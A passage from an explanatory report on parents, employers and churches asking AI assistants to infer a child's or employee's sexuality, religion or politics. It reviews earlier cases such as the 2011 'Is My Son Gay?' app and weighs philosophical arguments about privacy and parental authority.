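# Asking AI to infer a child's or employee's sexuality, religion or politics

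## Who asks, what they hand over and what they want to know

Parents, employers and religious bodies can give an AI system someone's messages, photos or browsing history and ask whether that person is gay, has left the faith or holds certain political views. Most of these systems are general assistants such as ChatGPT, which answer questions about almost any text or picture a user supplies. This report calls sexual orientation, religious belief and political views *sensitive traits*. The *requester* is the person who asks, and the *dependent* is the person they ask about and have authority over. "Dependent" mainly means a minor child and, more loosely, an employee.

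People wanted such answers well before AI assistants could give them, and two French companies offered to help. In September 2011 a developer called Emmene-moi released "Is My Son Gay?", an Android app that asked mothers 20 yes-or-no questions. The full list, published by HuffPost, included whether the son dressed up nicely, whether he liked football or diva singers, and whether he spent a long time in the bathroom. Five of the questions were about the parents, including whether they had divorced and whether they had wished for a girl before the birth. Another of those five was whether the mother had already wondered about her son's orientation, so the app presumably counted her suspicion as evidence that he was gay.

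SBS's *'Is My Son Gay?' Android app pulled* lists the app's three possible results as "gay", "normal and modern" and "not gay". A mother who got "not gay" read that she need not worry and still had a chance of becoming a grandmother. PinkNews' *French smartphone app ‘tells mothers if their son is gay’* reports that the "gay" result read "He is gay! ACCEPT IT!" and that the app cost 1.99 euros.

The app store description of "Is My Son Gay?" promised a "proven answer". After protests began, the makers called the app playful and said it was not based on scientific research. They had built it to promote a novel of the same name by Christophe de Baran, a gay writer, who said the purpose was to help mothers accept their sons. Stéphane Corbin of France's LGBT Federation found the app's clichés absurd and told the French site Rue89, in remarks translated by HuffPost, that judging boys by appearance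 was itself part of homophobia. The activist group AllOut campaigned against the app on Twitter, and McMillan, in *Google Drops ‘Is My Son Gay?’ App from Android Market*, described the removal as Google's response to that campaign. According to PrideNZ's *Google dumps "Is My Son Gay" app* (2011), Google said, "We remove apps that violate our policies."

De Baran's reply to the critics is harder to dismiss than the quiz. He asked to what extent it would be a problem for a mother to know that her son is gay, and argued that if it would be no problem, the app should upset nobody. Whether it would be a problem depends a good deal on the mother, and on whether the son wanted her to know.

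Fireworld, the second company, sold "invisible PC spy software". In 2017 L'Amicale des jeunes du Refuge, an activist group for young LGBT people, drew attention to an article on the firm's website that recommended the software to parents who wanted to find out whether a son was gay. The article began with clues much like the app's, including good grooming, shyness in childhood and a preference for theatre over football, according to the BBC's *French firm offered spyware to 'find out if your son is gay'*. It then told parents they could make sure by checking whether the boy had visited gay forums, getting into his Facebook account and reading his private messages. PinkNews' *Tech company sells spyware to parents* (2017) explained that the program would record his keystrokes, including passwords.

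Fireworld's stated reason was that a son's orientation bears on "the continuation of your family". The Independent's *French spyware company pedalled software to parents* noted that the same article also urged parents to accept a gay son and not be selfish. The firm took the article down, apologised, and said it had written it to rank well in search engines and never meant humans to read it. Its English-language site continued to suggest that customers monitor teenagers, employees and unfaithful spouses.

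### Traits people state and traits others infer

The two products relied on different kinds of evidence. The app used a mother's impressions, so its result could only be a guess. Fireworld's software could show her a message in which her son told a friend that he was gay. That would be a *stated trait*, which is one the person has put in plain words. A *trait inference* is a conclusion, based on indirect evidence, that a person has a trait they haven't stated.

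The distinction between direct and indirect evidence also applies to religion and politics. A daughter who writes to a cousin "I don't believe any of it any more" has stated her loss of faith. If she has only stopped opening her prayer app, her parents have to interpret that. An employee may say in a chat how he voted, or may only share articles that one party's supporters tend to like. Some indirect evidence looks firmer than it is, such as a visit to a gay forum, which a boy may make out of curiosity or for the sake of a friend.

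Much of the later argument depends on whether the requester has a plain statement of the trait or only evidence from which to infer it. Doubts about accuracy are a strong objection to relying on an inference and a much weaker one to relying on a statement, although people also joke, exaggerate and try out ideas in private messages. Concerns about privacy and what the requester will do next apply to both, perhaps more strongly to the statement, since it is more likely to be true and the child or employee chose whom to tell. An assistant may also reveal a stated trait that the requester didn't ask about. For example, a father who asks whether his son's messages show signs of bullying may get a summary that mentions that the son came out to a classmate.

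### What a general assistant changes

Fireworld's customers had to install a hidden program and then read through whatever it collected. A general assistant can do the reading, and sometimes it makes the hidden program unnecessary. A parent who can unlock a phone can copy a few months of messages into a chat window, add photos and a list of visited websites, and ask a question in ordinary language. *Profiling*, which means assembling a picture of someone from scattered traces, used to take so much expertise that researchers thought it too costly to do on a large scale. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes how a person can now instruct a language model, the kind of AI system behind these assistants, to pick out chosen attributes from a pile of posts. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that models can identify political alignment even from talk that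 is not explicitly political. If the assistant can browse the web, the requester may not need to supply any text. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that some assistants will look up a social media profile and guess its owner's politics, perhaps partly from the name alone.

People already commonly share other people's words with chatbots. Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025) describes women who upload screenshots of long text threads for a chatbot to analyse a date's behaviour. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) notes that users frequently disclose sensitive details about themselves and others, including religious affiliation. Most of this is probably harmless, and few of these users hold any power over the person they are discussing. But a parent who shares a child's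 messages can act on the chatbot's answer by taking away the child's phone or college fund.

Since August 2026, Mac users can also skip copying the messages. OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search and analyse conversations in Apple's Messages app, including SMS texts (MacRumors, *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac*, 2026). The user must install it and grant several system permissions. Nobody asks the other people in the conversations for consent, as Sataua's *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (2026) points out. OpenAI says the plugin reads messages only when a request requires them, doesn't index the message history, and keeps the content on the Mac by default.

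Paul Walsh, a security expert whom Sataua interviewed, compared the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the mobile security company Lookout thought the word was a little too strong, because spyware takes information without the user's permission and this feature stays off until the user turns it on. That is a fair defence for the user's own messages, but it does little to protect a teenager whose parent enables the feature on a Mac that receives the teenager's messages.

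The form of the answer has changed too. A mother could see how silly the 2011 questions were. An assistant writes several paragraphs of connected reasoning, perhaps quoting her son, and she may find the weak step much harder to spot. In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in language models' answers but no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. The models included GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, which are long out of date, but the weakness was in the readers, and there is no obvious reason why better-written explanations would make readers warier. Readers did lose confidence when an explanation included words such as "I am not sure".

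### The people who ask and their reasons

Parents are the largest group of likely requesters. The parent of a young child usually controls the device and may read everything on it, but parents of teenagers differ in how much they check. *How Teens and Parents Approach Screen Time* (Anderson, Faverio and Park, 2024) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,453 pairs of US parents and teenagers, conducted in autumn 2023. Half of the parents said they looked through their teen's phone, including 64% of those with a teenager aged 13 or 14 and 41% of those with a teenager aged 15 to 17. Parents also regularly buy monitoring software. The spyware seller mSpy said in 2015 that parents made up about 40% of its users (KrebsOnSecurity, 2018). BrightCanary, a newer product for families, monitored more than 500 million keystrokes in 2025 by the company's own count, published in *What 2025 Taught Us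 About Kids, Screens, and AI* (Paredes, 2025). These figures don't measure how many parents are looking for a sensitive trait, but they show that a great many already have material they could give an AI to infer one.

The parent of an adult child has lost most formal authority but may still own the house and pay the fees. Hotspots Magazine (2025), an LGBTQ publication, criticised advice that the conservative Christian organisation Focus on the Family gave to a parent whose college-age son called himself a gay Christian. The recommended house rules barred the son from discussing his sexuality with his younger siblings. The parent did not need to infer the son's sexuality because he had disclosed it, but the case shows how a parent who knows may then try to correct a child.

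An employer has a narrower kind of authority, over a person's livelihood. In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say* (2025) cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. They said Trump administration officials had told some government employees that the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was using AI to scan at least one agency's communications for hostility to the president. Fortune (2025) quoted a former federal worker, who was used to scrutiny on the job, as saying that "now, the stakes are higher".

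Religious bodies are harder to classify because a church or religious school may be an employer and may also have a say over someone's membership, ordination or place in a class. It can also act through parents, as when a pastor advises a family to find out what a child has been reading.

Requesters have roughly four kinds of motive. Some are worried, perhaps about bullying or an older stranger online. Some suspect that a child is gay and want to be ready with support. Some want to correct what they find, by bringing the child back to the faith or to heterosexuality. Others want grounds for discipline, which is the usual motive of an institution. One person can have several of these motives at once. Both French products contained both expressions of regret over lost grandchildren and instructions to accept the son.

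Google searches give some idea of how often people ask, but almost none of why they ask. The sociologist Tristan Bridges, writing in The Society Pages, found that people searched for "is my son gay" 28 times as often as "is my son gifted", and 4.7 times as often as "is my daughter gay". Emma Mishel and Mónica Caudillo suspected that worried parents of daughters might be using other words, so they added searches with "lesbian". Their article in Contexts, *Google searches show more worry over gay men and boys*, covers only the United States from 2007 to 2017 and reports a smaller gap, with searches about sons about twice as common on average. Mishel, Bridges and Caudillo later found the same tilt towards boys and men in *Google, Tell Me. Is He Gay?* (2022).

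Mishel and Caudillo strongly suspect that the tilt reflects a heavier stigma on gay men. Bridges allowed for more charitable explanations, such as parents hoping to help a son through a difficult time, and thought that several explanations were probably true at once. The data can't show which are right, because Google publishes only the relative popularity of a search, and two of the peaks coincide with a film called *Oy Vey! My Son Is Gay* and with press coverage of the 2011 app. An AI assistant faces a similar problem, since frightened and supportive parents ask it the same question and it can distinguish them only by what they say about themselves.

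### Terms for accuracy and exposure

Researchers who test whether traits can be inferred usually build a *classifier*, a program that sorts people into groups or scores how likely each person is to belong to one. Some classifiers use only a photograph of a person's face.

- The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the trait before anyone considers evidence about the individual.
- A *false positive* is a person whom the classifier labels as having a trait they do not have.
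- *Precision* is the share of people with the label who really have the trait.
- *Recall* is the share of people with the trait who get the label.
- *AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a classifier ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- *Self-presentation* is what people choose to show in a picture or profile, such as grooming, glasses, lighting and pose.

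*Outing* is revealing someone's sexual orientation to others without their consent. Those others include parents, so an assistant that correctly tells a mother her son is gay has outed him even if she never repeats it.

People take three main positions on how an assistant should respond to such a request. One is that it should refuse to identify the trait, whoever asks. Another is that it should help parents, because they are entitled to know such things about their children. The third is that it should help only in some cases, depending on factors such as the child's age, the requester's purpose or the kind of evidence.

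## The case for refusing whoever asks

On this view, an assistant should not tell anyone whether a particular person is gay, has left their religion or votes a certain way, however sympathetic the requester sounds. It may still talk with a worried mother about her son without drawing such conclusions about him.

An objection based only on error rates would weaken as the models improved. Defenders of refusal have four other arguments: that inferring the trait breaches the person's privacy, that believing it on such evidence wrongs them, that children should work out and disclose such things in their own time, and that an assistant can't tell a supportive parent from a dangerous one. Philosophers developed the privacy argument mostly with companies and governments in mind, so applying it to families takes some care.

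### Inference as a breach of privacy

An older view of privacy gives this complaint little support. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 1975 article shaped the philosophical debate, held that people who let others see a picture, even by carelessly leaving it out, have waived their right to keep it private. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, point out that the same reasoning would apply to whatever a viewer can infer from the picture. A father allowed to look at his daughter's photos would then be free to infer whatever he could from them.

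Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* replaces the line between private and public with norms about where information may go. Her paper *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes these norms with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the "transmission principle", or the terms on which the information is shared. Suppose a boy messages a friend about a crush. He is the sender and the subject, his friend is the recipient, and they both understand that the message is confidential. If his mother pastes the thread into an assistant and asks whether he is gay, she and an AI company become recipients, the message is no longer confidential, and the information changes from a remark about one crush to a conclusion about his orientation. Similarly, an employee who asks for Friday afternoons off to pray shares that information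 so the employer can plan shifts, and an employer who uses it to infer the employee's politics breaks those terms.

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, used the theory to condemn public surveillance. Families are a harder case because people disagree about the norms. Many parents who look through their teenager's phone would presumably say that parents in their home may read anything. Contextual integrity can explain why the teenager feels betrayed, but deciding which norms a family should have takes further argument.

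Rumbold and Wilson argue more directly that nobody can waive a right by accident, just as a driver who leaves the keys in the car hasn't given the car away. They think the right to privacy still covers information people never meant to reveal, even if others can infer it from what they did mean to reveal. They imagine an actress called Annabel who posts her DNA online to promote medical research, unaware that it shows she has a rare disorder. In their view, a geneticist who discovers the disorder and tells the newspapers violates her right to privacy, although she published the data herself.

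The real case that opens their article is closer to that of a worried parent. In 2014 the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress. Samaritans meant to help, but nobody asked the people who had written the tweets. The charity said that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public, but following an outcry it took the app down for good nine days after the launch.

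Rumbold and Wilson conclude from such cases that one should leave alone any information one has reason to think the person wished to keep private. They would allow a search of tweets for signs of flu, which few people hide. Parents who ask an AI about a trait usually do so because the child hasn't told them, and that is some reason to think the child doesn't want them to know. The reason is strong for sexuality, or for lost faith in a devout home, but weaker for politics, which may never have come up.

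*Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2021) objects to using other people's data to make predictions about someone. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) gives the example of Facebook users who state their sexual orientation on their profiles, and so supply the training data for a model that can estimate the orientation of users who deliberately left that line blank. Language models are similar, since they learn from other people's text what lapsed believers or gay teenagers tend to write. Mühlhoff also describes a "prediction gap" between a statistic about a population and a statement about one person. The data might support the claim that, say, 70% of boys who write like this are gay, but telling a mother that her son is gay is still a guess about him.

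Under the 2021 definition, a prediction violates someone's predictive privacy only if it leads to decisions that affect somebody's well-being or freedom. Under the 2023 definition, it is enough that unequal treatment could result. The 2023 definition suits this case better because an assistant has to answer before anyone knows what the parent will decide.

In the doctoral dissertation *Don't Look*, Munch (2021) compares statistical inference to using an X-ray device to look at someone's private property. Both can tell a snoop much the same thing, so whatever makes the X-ray wrong, such as the risk of misuse, seems to count against the inference too. Munch also thinks privacy can cover other people's high confidence about one's private affairs, so the snoop doesn't have to be certain.

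Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, argues against Rumbold and Wilson that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they want from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one of Mainz's cases, Jones likes to tell his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, finds that owners of that model tend to vote Republican and uses his computer to infer how Jones probably votes, which Jones would rather he didn't know. Mainz can't see where a violation could have occurred, since every step was innocent. If Rumbold and Wilson were right, Mainz argues, a Tim who already knew the statistic would have to avoid seeing Jones's truck or hearing about it.

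That result is awkward for Rumbold and Wilson. But Mainz's principle covers only information that the requester obtained legitimately. It gives the most support to an employer who reads an employee's public posts and the least to a parent who has secretly installed monitoring software. It doesn't settle the case of a parent who pays for the phone and reads it openly, because much of the disagreement is about whether that reading is legitimate.

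### People guess such things all the time

Mainz also raises the obvious objection that if inferring such things breaches privacy, nearly everyone breaches it regularly. An aunt might guess that her nephew is gay because he never mentions girls, or colleagues might work out how someone votes from a joke at lunch.

Rumbold and Wilson accept part of this. In one of their examples, a person works out from cues at a family meal that their sister has lost her job. They say the duty not to draw a conclusion lapses when people can't help drawing it. Someone who sets out to infer what the sister is hiding infringes her right, but a good enough reason, such as getting the family to support her, can justify that.

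Asking an assistant is a deliberate act, though, because the mother has to copy the messages, paste them in and type a question. Munch argues in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy* that every violation of the right to privacy involves inquiry, which means wanting the answer to a question and taking steps to get it, or at least involves steps that could form part of an inquiry. The mother is inquiring in this sense, whereas the aunt has only noticed something. If the assistant refuses, the mother can still make her own guesses about her son.

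The exception for good reasons is more of a problem for people who want the assistant to refuse everyone. If wanting to support a sister can justify prying, wanting to support a son presumably can too. Rumbold and Wilson's account then supports a presumption against answering, but defenders of blanket refusal still have to explain why the assistant shouldn't make exceptions for well-meaning parents.

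### Wronging someone by what one believes

The philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that a belief can wrong the person it is about, whether or not the believer acts on it. They call this *doxastic wronging*. In Basu's example, someone assumes, because of a diner's race, that he will tip badly. Basu thinks the diner has a complaint even if the assumption turns out to be correct.

Suppose an assistant tells a father that his daughter has stopped believing in God, based on how her messages resemble those of other people who have. Even if this is true, she could object that he settled something so personal by treating her as one of a type, when he could have asked her or waited for her to tell him.

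The usual objection is that merely believing something about a person doesn't wrong them. Thomson held that a person can violate someone's privacy by looking or listening, but never just by knowing something. Mainz adds that a racist violates no one's rights until they act on their racist thoughts. People also have limited control over what they believe, and it seems unfair to blame them for what they can't help.

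In *Don't Look*, Munch replies that if people do have enough control over their beliefs, the interests that justify privacy rights also give them a duty to suspend judgement about other people's private affairs. Munch admits that whether people have this control is controversial, but the case for an AI assistant refusing doesn't depend on it. The father can't choose to disbelieve a persuasive answer once he has read it, but he can easily choose not to ask. Expecting him not to type a question is much less demanding than expecting Tim to put his fingers in his ears, which may be absurd.

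A more serious difficulty is that these beliefs, unlike the assumption that someone tips badly, needn't be insulting. A loving mother who believes her child is gay, or a socialist, thinks less of the child for it only if she looks down on gay people or socialists, and she may not. The complaint must then be about how she reached the belief, which makes it very similar to the complaint about privacy. Defenders of refusal could probably drop this argument more easily than any of their others.

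### The right to an open future

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg described rights that adults must hold in trust for a child. A two-month-old baby can't walk, but cutting off its legs would already violate its future right to walk. Feinberg thought parents can likewise close off important choices, including religious ones, before the child is old enough to make them.

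Feinberg was writing about what adults do to a child's options, and applying his idea to what they find out about the child takes a further step. Defenders of refusal can argue that a child has an interest in working out these traits without a premature verdict. Nobody chooses an orientation, so a teenager mainly needs time to understand it and find words for it. A teenager's religious or political views, however, may change within months. Parents who read that their daughter "has left the faith" may treat a passing doubt as a settled fact, and their reaction may make the doubt permanent.

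The child also has an interest in choosing whom to tell, and when. A boy can't choose when to come out to his mother if she already knows. Rumbold and Wilson rely on a related idea from the philosopher Andrei Marmor, who grounds the right to privacy in people's interest in having reasonable control over how they present themselves to others. Adults have this interest too, including an employee who is out to two colleagues but not to the manager.

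A parent's knowledge does not by itself limit a child's options, and it can help protect them. A mother who knows that her son is gay could move him from a hostile school or keep a hostile uncle away. For some children, that protection would be worth more than the chance to tell her themselves. Whether it is worth more depends heavily on the mother, and her son has known her all his life. He may be silent because of how he thinks she would react, although he may also just be embarrassed.

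### One answer for everyone who asks

A school counsellor who knows the family might reasonably answer one mother and refuse another. An assistant usually has only the text of the request, and asking parents why they want to know is of limited help. A dangerous parent can type "I just want to support him" and may even mean it, since some parents who try to change a child's orientation consider that support. The assistant therefore has to respond in much the same way to everyone who sends a given request, and its designers are choosing a policy for all of them.

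An example with invented numbers shows how to compare the expected results of answering everyone and refusing everyone. Suppose 1,000 parents of gay sons who haven't come out to them send the same request, and the assistant would answer correctly each time. 950 of the parents would respond kindly, and 50 would do something seriously harmful, such as throwing their son out. Count the benefit of a kind parent learning sooner as 1 and the harm done by a dangerous parent as 50. Answering everyone then produces 950 of benefit and 50 × 50 = 2,500 of harm, a total of −1,550. Refusing everyone counts as 0, so it is the better policy even though 95% of the parents are kind.

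More generally, let *d* be the share of requesters who are dangerous, *b* the benefit when a kind parent learns the answer, and *h* the harm when a dangerous one does. Answering does more harm than good when *d* × *h* > (1 − *d*) × *b*, or equivalently when *d* > *b* / (*b* + *h*). With the numbers above, that threshold is 1/51, or about 2%.

The result depends on the numbers chosen. If the harm is only 10 times the benefit, the threshold rises to about 9%, and answering all 1,000 parents gives a total of +450. If the harm is 50 times the benefit but half of the dangerous parents would have found out anyway, answering causes only half as much harm, and the total is −300. If instead ten of the kind parents would use the answer to prevent a suicide attempt, the total is −560 if each prevented attempt counts as 100, and +940 if each counts as 250.

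The argument depends on what happens to children whose parents find out, which probably differs between sexuality, religion and politics. Defenders of refusal have a fair case that *b* is usually small. A kind mother can let her son know that she would accept a gay child and then wait, so a refusal mostly delays her. *d* is harder to estimate. The relevant figure is the share of dangerous people among those who ask, not among parents in general. Parents whose children don't confide in them may be more likely to ask an assistant, but so may gentle parents who are anxious about saying the wrong thing.

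The argument for refusing is much stronger when an employer asks. An employee gains little or nothing when a manager learns that she is a lesbian or an atheist, so *b* is close to zero, and even a small share of hostile managers makes refusal the better policy.

### Perfect accuracy and plain statements

Two hypothetical cases show how much each argument depends on the evidence being weak. In the first, the assistant's inferences are always right. In the second, the person has stated the trait, as when a son has written "I'm gay" to a friend.

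| Argument | If the inference is always right | If the messages state the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Inference breaches privacy | Survives | The objection to inferring lapses, but the objection to prying remains |
| The belief wrongs the person | Weaker | Mostly lapses |
| The child's open future | Survives | Survives for disclosure, weaker for working things out |
| One answer for everyone | Survives | Survives, but a refusal may prevent less |

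Perfect accuracy would barely weaken the privacy argument. Annabel, for example, did have the disorder. Mühlhoff says that accurate predictions do not make it more legitimate to treat people differently. Munch goes further with the case of Shoshana, who reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she forms only false beliefs. She has still violated Linda's right to privacy, which suggests that the prying itself is wrong, whatever it reveals. As for expected harm, perfect accuracy would protect boys whom the assistant might have mislabelled as gay, but it would also give every dangerous parent of a gay son the right answer. The argument from doxastic wronging is weakened most, because a belief based on flawless evidence is hard to criticise as hasty.

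Mühlhoff's objection does not apply to a plain statement, since nobody has to compare the boy with anyone else. His mother can hardly wrong him by believing what he wrote. But he wrote it to a friend, and contextual integrity applies to that message as much as to a subtle clue. Rumbold and Wilson discuss an email that reaches the wrong person, and they think it obvious that the accidental recipient should neither read it nor pass it on. The boy has also worked out enough to put it into words, though "I think I might be bi" at fourteen still leaves much undecided.

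The policy argument is somewhat weaker when the person asking could learn the answer without the assistant. A mother who has the message in front of her doesn't need an assistant to explain it, so refusing would protect her son very little. But if she has uploaded 20,000 messages she hasn't read, the assistant's search may be the only way she would ever find that one.

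## The case that parents are entitled to know

People who think parents are entitled to know believe an AI assistant should answer a mother who uploads 20,000 of her son's messages, whether she asks about bullying or his sexuality. She chooses his school and his doctor, and nobody at the software company has met him, so she may find it strange that the company decides what she can learn from the messages.

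Philosophers developed most of the theory behind this view in debates about schools and religious upbringing. They disagree about where parents' authority comes from, and some of their answers support the claim that parents are entitled to know much more strongly than others do.

### Authority that comes from a duty

Melissa Moschella, a natural law philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, gives one of the fullest defences of parental authority in *The Pre-Political Origins of Parental Rights*. She argues that people owe most to those who are closest to them and need them most. Nobody is closer to a young child than its parents, and a young child needs help with nearly everything, so parents have the weightiest duty to look after the child's well-being, including its moral and spiritual well-being. Because children can't yet make good decisions for themselves, parents can fulfil this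 duty only if they have the authority to decide for them. In her view, the state recognises this authority but doesn't grant it, and may override parents only for abuse or neglect, "non-ideologically defined", or a serious threat to public order. Advocacy groups have taken up the argument. The Family Policy Institute of Washington's *Parental Authority* repeats Moschella's description of the family as "a little sovereign community".

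Defenders who argue from parents' authority to a right to know need a further premise, that people who must decide for someone else are entitled to the facts the decision depends on. This is plausible, since a guardian who had to choose a treatment without seeing the medical records would rightly complain. Moschella comes close to relying on the premise in *Parental Rights* (2020), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The paper criticises schools that treat a child as a different gender while deliberately hiding this from the parents.

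The same paper adds an argument from conscience. Many parents regard raising a child as a religious duty they must carry out themselves. Moschella compares a state that tells parents to leave education to the experts with one that forbids a Catholic to attend church and sends a more devout person instead.

Moschella's account of personal duties also raises a difficulty for parents who ask an AI. Some duties, such as listening to a friend in distress, must be done in person, whereas a teacher may let a machine mark multiple-choice tests. Getting to know one's son seems much more like listening to a friend than like marking a test. Moschella could reply that parents may enlist helpers, including doctors and pastors, and that a mother might use the AI like a counsellor, to prepare for a conversation she will have herself. That reply is reasonable, but it supports asking how to talk to her son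 more strongly than asking whether he is gay.

### The parents' own interest

The political theorist William Galston (2004) gives parents a claim in their own right. In *Freedom of Conscience*, he defends "expressive liberty", a presumption that people may live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning and value. For many adults, raising children is a large part of that. Devout parents who hope to pass on their faith have a stake in whether their daughter still believes. If they don't know that she has stopped, they might spend a year preparing her for a confirmation she privately thinks is a sham. Their stake in her politics is usually smaller, while their stake in her sexuality depends on whether their way of life has rules about it, or on how much they were counting on a traditional marriage.

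Galston limits this claim himself. In *Parents, Government, and Children* (2012), he doubts that children have a right to an open future, but still holds that the separateness of each child's existence limits the parents' expressive liberty. The 2004 lecture also praises the US Supreme Court for protecting a "sphere of intellect and spirit" from officials who made Jehovah's Witness children salute the flag. Galston is concerned there with intrusion by the state. But the daughter has such a sphere too, and it would be odd if a headteacher wronged her gravely by prying into it and her father didn't wrong her at all by doing the same. Galston could answer, correctly, that a father has responsibilities towards her that an official lacks, but they give him a reason to pry only when prying helps him meet them.

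Robinson (2017), in *Liberal-Democratic States Should Privilege Parental Efforts to Instill Identities and Values*, argues that passing on a way of life is good for the children themselves. The evidence comes mostly from studies of young immigrants. Those who identified with their parents' ethnic culture tended to be better adjusted, as did those whose values were closer to their parents'. In a survey of 12,386 young Americans, those who had reached a clear ethnic identity reported higher self-esteem. These are correlations, and happier children may find it easier to embrace their parents' culture. They also concern whether children share their parents' values, not whether parents know which values a child has dropped. Robinson also reports that among mothers and daughters in Luxembourg, the mothers' affection didn't seem to depend on agreement about values, which is mildly encouraging for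 parents who do find out.

### A trust held for the child

Other philosophers treat parental authority as a trust that parents hold for the child's benefit. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift defend a version that grants parents less authority than Moschella or Galston would. In *The Goods of Parenting* (2014), they agree that adults have a weighty interest in being parents, but they think the value of parenting lies in looking after a child's interests within a loving relationship. Their reply to critics, *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity* (2015), describes parents' rights as the minimum compatible with such a relationship.

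A trust of this sort limits the authority it gives parents. Swift, in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, borrows a principle from the philosopher Shelley Burtt that authority over other people should go only as far as is needed to make up for the deficits that justify it. A six-year-old can't judge which strangers are safe, so her parents may check who is writing to her. A fifteen-year-old who hasn't told his parents that he is gay may be inexperienced in many ways, but his silence isn't necessarily poor judgement, and it may be sensible if he has heard them call homosexuality wicked.

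Swift also thinks parents exceed their authority when they deliberately steer a child towards their own religious views, even out of love. On this view, a father who wants to know whether his daughter has lost her faith so that he can bring her back to church would have an improper purpose. This objection would not apply if he wanted to know why she had stopped eating.

Swift admits that parents who deny the importance of a child's autonomy will reject the account. Moschella also thinks parents hold their authority for the child's good, but she lets them judge what that good is, short of abuse or neglect. To a mother who believes that her son's salvation is at stake, his loss of faith may be more urgent than a broken leg. Swift concludes that every resolution of her conflict involves some moral loss, because she can't love her son in the way he needs without pressuring him. So how far a trust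 limits parents depends largely on who decides what is good for the child.

Swift also partly accepts a milder objection, that parents have lives of their own and shouldn't have to justify every choice by the child's interests. For example, they may take their children on holiday to places the parents want to see. If parents' questions are treated the same way, a father would only have to show that asking about his son's sexuality wouldn't deprive the boy of anything he needs, not that it would help him. That would still be hard to show if the son is frightened of his father.

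### Whether guiding requires knowing

Even if parents have the authority to guide a child's beliefs, it doesn't follow that they are entitled to a report on what those beliefs are. Ebels-Duggan, in *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, argues that the state should give parents considerable latitude in choosing the worldview in which their children are educated, since most parents regard shaping what a child values as one of their central obligations. Ebels-Duggan rejects schooling that hides other ways of life, but thinks a school can present one view as true while teaching about others. This argument concerns what adults teach. Parents can take a daughter to church, explain why they believe and answer the doubts she raises without knowing which doubts she keeps to herself.

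Defenders might reply that a good teacher always checks what a pupil has learned before moving on, but teachers usually check by asking the pupil, who knows they are checking. The argument from guidance also hardly applies to sexual orientation, which parents can't teach. Parents who want to know whether a son is gay have to argue mainly that they need to know in order to support or protect him.

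### Knowing in order to help

Parents' need to know is probably their best argument. A mother who doesn't know that her son is gay may laugh at a joke that hurts him, or send him to a summer camp where he will be miserable. He may also wrongly expect her to reject him, when she would have been his strongest ally. Even Brighouse and Swift accept that parents may arrange a child's social life to weaken a destructive friendship, which parents can hardly do if they don't know about the friendship.

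The argument is strongest when a parent has to make a decision that depends on the trait, but often there is no such decision. A mother can ask whether anyone is threatening her son, or whether an adult stranger is trying to meet him, and an assistant can answer without discussing his orientation. But questions about his safety can't always be separated from his orientation. If classmates are sending him homophobic abuse, a useful account of the bullying will include what they are saying, and she may draw her own conclusions.

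Parents also point out that they may already read a young child's messages, so it seems arbitrary to forbid them to use AI to help. But people usually accept parents reading messages because it keeps the child safe, which doesn't obviously justify looking for everything. An inference also goes further than help with reading, because it gives the parent a conclusion that the messages don't contain.

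The parents' argument is stronger when the child has stated the trait. If a mother asks for a full summary of her son's messages and the assistant, without telling her, leaves out the one in which he comes out, the summary is misleading, and her complaint resembles Moschella's about schools. An assistant could avoid misleading her by telling every parent beforehand that its summaries leave out such things. If it mentioned the omission only when there was something to omit, she could infer that her son had disclosed something of this kind.

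### A company's values in place of the family's

Some defenders object mainly to who decides what the assistant withholds. Public Discourse (2025), a conservative online journal, criticises the political theorist Amy Gutmann for holding that, between parents and the state, there is no a priori reason to favour "one paternalistic agent over another". An AI company would be another paternalistic agent, and an unelected one. The Claremont Review of Books retells a story in which Phil Gramm, a former senator from Texas, said on television that parents cared more about their children than the state ever would. When another speaker insisted that she cared about Gramm's children too, he asked her what their names were.

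The principle that families decide for themselves has protected others besides conservative Christians. In *Natural Law, Parental Rights, and the Defense of “Liberal” Limits on Government*, Moschella (2023) discusses Edgardo Mortara, a Jewish boy whom Pope Pius IX took from his parents to give him a Catholic education. Moschella sees parallels between defences of the Pope and present-day arguments for overriding parents who oppose a child's gender transition. Anyone who would let outsiders overrule parents for the child's own good has to explain why the Pope was wrong.

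Moschella's principle restrains coercion, however, and a company that declines to answer doesn't take a child from his parents, as Pius IX did, or stop the mother from reading the messages herself. If parents ask a pastor whether their son is gay, he may decline to guess, and few people would say that he had usurped their authority.

The best reply to this is that the rules of a handful of AI companies affect millions, while one pastor's scruples affect a few families. Moschella similarly argues that because no education is neutral, public schools should tell parents in advance about sensitive lessons, grant exemptions where possible and leave parents free to choose another school. The equivalent here would be for AI companies to publish their rules and for families to choose among assistants with different ones. This demand for openness seems fair, but it doesn't show that any particular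 company must answer such questions. Answering isn't neutral either, since it puts the mother's wish to know ahead of her son's wish not to tell her.

### Treating parents as suspects

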